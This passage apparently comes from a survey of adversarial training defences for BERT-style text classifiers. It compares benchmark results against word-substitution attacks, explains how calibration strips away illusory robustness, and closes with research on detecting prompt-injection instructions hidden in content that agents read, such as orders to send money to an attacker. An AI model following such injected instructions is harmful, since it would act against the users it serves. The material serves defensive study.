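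On AG News, FreeLB++ beat every other defence against TextFooler by a wide margin (the standard error for 1,000 texts is about 1.5 points), but it did no better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack. Its larger perturbations may have covered the neighbours that TextFooler draws on but not the words that BERT proposes. But on IMDB, FreeLB++ nearly doubled FreeLB's accuracy under BERT-Attack, so this explanation cannot be complete.

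Adding crafted texts to the training data worked well on AG News but poorly on IMDB, probably because IMDB reviews are much longer. This defence also had an advantage because the attack was known in advance.

Li and colleagues then varied the norm bound $\epsilon$ on AG News.

| Method | $\epsilon$ | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
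| PGD | 1, or no bound | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1, or no bound | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

A bound of 1 gives the same results as no bound because the steps never make the perturbation that large. Raising the bound from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler. FreeLB's accuracy also rose steadily under TextFooler but stayed roughly level under BERT-Attack.

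Without a bound on the perturbations, clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both FreeLB++ and PGD, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that with more steps, the perturbed embeddings become too unlike the original text to be useful training examples.

Their FreeLB baseline may be unusually weak. They cite 0.01 as a typical bound for the method, whereas Zhu and colleagues mostly used bounds of 0.15 to 0.6. Some of the improvement in FreeLB++ may therefore come from returning to perturbations of the size FreeLB's designers intended.

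#### When the attacker uses other synonyms

DNE and ASCC are region-based defences, which train the classifier on points between the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. SAFER also uses synonyms, but to make many randomly altered copies of a text, and it averages the predictions over them.

DNE, ASCC and SAFER all depend on the defender's synonym list. In the main comparison, the attacker and the defender built their lists from different embeddings. When Li and colleagues let the defender use the attacker's list, accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. Even before this change, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

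In practice, a defender can't choose the attacker's synonym list, so the lower figures are the realistic ones. Embedding perturbations bounded only by their length have an advantage here because they don't need a synonym list.

### A study in which embedding training did not help

Altinisik and colleagues viewed embedding perturbations much less favourably. They fine-tuned a small BERT and attacked it with TextFooler, A2T, PSO and BAE, which masks words and uses BERT to fill the gaps. As defences, they tested PGD, A2T, A2T's variant with a masked language model, training on texts from BERT-Attack, and back-translation, which adds copies of the training texts translated into another language and back.

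The table shows their results for models trained on IMDB. The average covers all four attacks, and lower is better for both attack columns. The Yelp column shows how well the models classified reviews from a source they were not trained on.

| Training | Average attack success | TextFooler success | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy | Fine-tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 80.6% | 93.49% | 91.24% | 79 min |
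| PGD on embeddings | 66.2% | 94.7% | 93.80% | 92.11% | 158 min |
| A2T | 59.5% | 86.5% | 92.59% | 89.97% | 1,600 min |
| A2T with a masked language model | 49.2% | 65.3% | 92.70% | 89.15% | 1,494 min |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 72.8% | 92.63% | 90.04% | 1,495 min |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 45.9% | 93.44% | 91.50% | 210 min |

PGD gave the best accuracy on both sets of clean reviews but did not lower the average attack success rate. It made the classifier more vulnerable to TextFooler and to PSO, whose success rate rose from 46.4% to 66.2%. But it lowered A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% and BAE's from 68.8% to 61.0%.

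Training on word substitutions improved robustness but took about ten times as long as PGD and lowered accuracy, particularly on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues think some substitutions changed a text's meaning while its label stayed the same.

Back-translation was the most effective defence on IMDB, even though it doesn't target the classifier's weaknesses. This may be because long reviews give a translation system more room to produce varied paraphrases. On the short snippets of Rotten Tomatoes, back-translation and A2T were about equally effective. Average attack success there was 62.0% without a defence, 60.5% with PGD, 56.5% with back-translation and 56.1% with A2T.

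### Whether perturbation size explains the disagreement

Altinisik and colleagues used three PGD steps and a norm bound of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest bound Li and colleagues tried. PGD at that smallest bound raised accuracy under TextFooler by less than three points, so 0.003 is probably too small to offer any protection.

A third study, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024), helps to test this. It trained DeBERTa with the settings from Li and colleagues' benchmark. The norm bound was 1.0, but each perturbation started at a length of about 0.05 and took only five steps of 0.03, so none could be longer than about 0.2. The table compares TextFooler's success rates before and after PGD training. The rates for DeBERTa are calculated from the published accuracies.

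| Study | Model and data | Largest perturbation | Success, ordinary → PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BERT, AG News | 0.01 | 79.6% → 77.0% |
| Li and colleagues | BERT, AG News | 0.1 | 79.6% → 54.3% |
| Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa, AG News | about 0.2 | 66% → 51% |
| Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | about 0.2 | 80% → 77% |
| Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa, tweets sorted by emotion | about 0.2 | 94% → 95% |
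| Altinisik and colleagues | BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.003 | 82.1% → 87.8% |
| Altinisik and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | 0.003 | 80.6% → 94.7% |

The lengths are only roughly comparable because embeddings differ in scale between models, but the AG News results support the idea that size affects resistance. Size alone is not enough, since the same settings that clearly helped DeBERTa on AG News did little on Rotten Tomatoes and nothing on tweets. Tweets are short, and often one word decides the emotion, so replacing a single word may be enough to change the prediction.

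The small size of the perturbations also doesn't explain why PGD raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB by 14 points. A perturbation too small to matter should have left that rate about the same. The cause may be another part of the set-up, because A2T also did badly in the same study. Yoo and Qi found that A2T training made BERT more resistant to TextFooler on IMDB, but Altinisik and colleagues found that it made BERT more vulnerable. A smaller BERT, a different training schedule or different limits on the attack could all contribute to this discrepancy. At most, the evidence suggests that tiny perturbations probably explain the lack of protection and that something else explains the harm. Repeating the IMDB experiment with a bound of 0.1 or more would resolve much of this uncertainty.

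### Robustness that comes from extreme confidence

Some defences score well only because they disrupt the attacker's search. TextFooler relies on small changes in the classifier's probabilities to find the important words. Raina and colleagues showed that a classifier with extreme confidence hides those changes without becoming harder to fool.

They demonstrated this with the temperature $T$, a number that divides every class score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

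Suppose a classifier gives the scores 4 and 0 to two classes, and deleting a word lowers the first score to 3. At $T = 1$, the probability of the first class falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attacker can see that the word matters. At $T = 0.1$, dividing by $T$ makes the first score 40 before the deletion and 30 after it. Both probabilities are then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and the attacker sees no change. The classifier still makes the same decisions as at $T = 1$, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is largest.

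With two classes and exact arithmetic, lowering the temperature would not change the ranking of the words, so rounding probably causes the attack to misrank them. In Raina and colleagues' experiment on Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's word rankings for the overconfident and original classifiers had a correlation of only 0.29.

#### Removing the illusion

An attacker can reverse the effect by choosing a new temperature, for example one that calibrates the classifier so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration requires the class scores and some labelled texts. The attacker then crafts texts against the rescaled classifier and submits them to the original.

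The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes.

| Classifier | Standard attack | Attack after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, with confidence raised artificially | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PGD | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| FreeLB | 19.51% | 19.50% |
| ASCC | 15.13% | 15.10% |
| Crafted texts added | 22.36% | 22.36% |
| PGD, with normalised weight gradients | 58.02% | 17.73% |

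Raising the classifier's confidence appeared to triple its robustness, but calibration removed the whole gain. Very low confidence also appeared to increase robustness, though by less. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective removed this smaller gain, but calibration did not.

The last row shows that a developer can create this problem by accident. Scaling the weight gradient to a fixed length at every update made the classifiers almost 100% confident. PGD and FreeLB always scale the embedding gradient, but that is a different operation and does not cause the problem.

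Attacking an undefended model and reusing the resulting texts is a poor substitute for calibrating an overconfident classifier before attacking it. When Raina and colleagues tested another such classifier, its accuracy was 52.47% on the reused texts and 18.36% when they attacked it after calibration.

#### What this means for the earlier results

Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6% when it counted the votes of the altered copies instead of averaging their scores. The copies usually vote the same way, so a single edit barely changes the vote shares. Li and colleagues recognised that voting mainly hides useful feedback from attacks that depend on scores, and recommended averaging for fair comparisons.

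The robustness of FreeLB++ is uncertain. Raina and colleagues tested FreeLB with five steps, and a classifier trained with 30 unbounded steps might have a different level of confidence. The 51.5% on AG News can't be taken at face value until FreeLB++ is tested with a calibrated attack. The same test would be worthwhile for HotFlip training, A2T and the contrastive method of Meng and colleagues, although the crafted texts in the table gave no sign of illusory robustness.

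The results for ordinary PGD, FreeLB and ASCC hold up under this check on Rotten Tomatoes, the only dataset on which Raina and colleagues report it for these methods. All the error rates on unaltered texts are unaffected, because temperature does not change which class a model predicts.

Raina and colleagues also used temperature to make classifiers more robust. They trained at $T = 200$, which brings the predicted probabilities closer together during training, so the network learns larger gaps between its class scores. When measured after calibration, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The gain under attack was larger than that from PGD or FreeLB on this dataset, and the method requires no perturbations.

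### Removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, also protected classifiers without perturbing anything. Their method, PURE, changes the vectors that a transformer produces in its last layer. The vectors of a text's $n$ tokens form a matrix $X$, and these vectors tend to share one dominant direction $v_1$, the first principal component. PURE subtracts the part of every vector that lies along it:

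$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\, v_1^\top$$

It then mixes the remaining vectors using self-attention without trainable weights, averages them and passes the result to the classifier. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual. The idea is that the dominant direction mostly reflects very common words and gives attackers an easy way to move a text across the decision boundary.

On SST-2, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 6.32% with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.76% with FreeLB, 12.63% with PGD and 30.37% with PURE. PURE reduced clean accuracy from 92.09% to 90.88%. In a timing test, PURE took 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB 2.6 times and PGD 3.3 times. Wang and colleagues did not include FreeLB++, the strongest embedding method in the earlier benchmark.

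Part of PURE's advantage comes from randomness. To save time, it estimates the dominant direction with a randomised algorithm, so the same text can get slightly different scores on different runs. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.49% on SST-2. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, it was 3.86%, compared with 17.22% for the randomised version and 2.32% with no defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictability makes effective attacks harder to craft. That may be true, but noisy scores can also hide useful edits from an attacker, as extreme confidence does, and averaging the scores over several runs might reveal them.

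PURE was also much weaker on Qwen2.5, a language model trained to predict the next word. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.66% to 9.06%. Removing three directions instead of one raised it to 13.18%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 91.16%.

PGD and FreeLB, the baselines in this study, both raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on all six datasets, so the harm from embedding training that Altinisik and colleagues observed looks like the exception. But these standard methods often provide little protection. On Rotten Tomatoes, PGD raised accuracy from 5.35% to 11.35%, so the defended classifier still got almost nine out of ten snippets wrong.

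### Larger attack budgets and other kinds of edits

Accuracy under attack also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. In their study of search and reward models, Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidate texts in each round. Attacks that took replacement words from a masked language model succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model, however it was trained, so the researchers compared how many edits an attack needed. They also found that smaller attack budgets made models look more robust than they were. This is a reason to read the scores in Li and colleagues' benchmark as measuring how long models delay attacks as much as whether they prevent them.

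By this measure, embedding perturbations gave some protection against word replacement, but training on edited text gave more. For reward models, masked-language-model attacks needed an average of 48.6 edits without adversarial training, 65.8 with PGD and 76.2 with HotFlip training. Training on simple random edits, such as swapped letters and deleted words, raised the number to 71.4. Combining PGD with several kinds of edited text did best, at 83.1.

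Tamber and colleagues also trained each type of model at several strengths and checked whether stronger training made it more robust. Against masked-language-model replacements, the correlation between training strength and robustness was 0.68 for random edits and 0.47 for PGD in one type of search model. In reward models, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.17. Random edits take little compute because they need no gradient, and they outperformed embedding perturbations even against an attack they were not designed for.

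Random changes also did surprisingly well in work on CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in a shared embedding space. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder to resist typos. Its method, LEAF, picks 50 random positions in a sentence, tries a space at each, and keeps the position where the space does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. The encoder learns to give the altered sentence nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Like virtual adversarial training, this needs no labels.

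CLIP can sort news articles without training on news topics by comparing each article's embedding with those of the topic names. LEAF raised CLIP's accuracy on AG News from 44.5% to 63.3% under an attack that changes one character. Training on one random change per sentence, without searching for the most harmful one, achieved about half of that gain. Training on random character changes barely helped in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, but their attacker could change up to 10% of an article's characters. Training on random changes may be enough to resist a single changed character but not a planned series of changes.

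Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose character-level attacks over word-level ones because the latter often change the meaning of the text. They also forbade training edits that produced a new English word. Removing this rule made the text encoder more robust to typos but made CLIP noticeably worse at classifying images.

### Detecting malicious instructions

The most favourable recent evidence for perturbing embeddings comes from a security task: detecting instructions that attackers hide in the web pages, emails and program output that AI agents read. Such an instruction might tell an agent to send money to the attacker's account. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a small classifier to find sentences containing these instructions and remove them before the agent reads the text. The classifier's input combines an embedding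 of the sentence with a measure of how much the sentence changes the embedding of the user's request and the surrounding text.

One study compared two kinds of adversarial training. The first altered the classifier's input vector with a single signed gradient step from a random start, much like the fast gradient sign method. The second used a language model to paraphrase the malicious instructions, without checking which paraphrases fooled the classifier. For both, the study varied the share of altered examples in the training data. A larger share made attacks less likely to succeed, but it also made the classifier remove more harmless sentences, which left the agent less able to do its work.

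The attack used to test the classifiers repeatedly rewrote its instructions in response to how the defended agent behaved. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, it succeeded 52.5% of the time with no defence and 8.0% of the time with the classifier before adversarial training. Adversarial training could reduce the rate to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks. The two methods offered nearly the same trade-offs, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. The agent lost almost no usefulness on banking tasks, but on tasks involving the software site GitHub it lost a good deal for little extra protection.

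Embedding perturbations may transfer to real text more easily in this setting than in the experiments with TextFooler. Liu and colleagues perturbed vectors that summarise a whole sentence and its context. A good encoder gives a sentence and its paraphrase similar vectors, so a small shift can resemble a rewording. In the word-embedding setting, the embedding of a real replacement word may lie well outside the norm bound.
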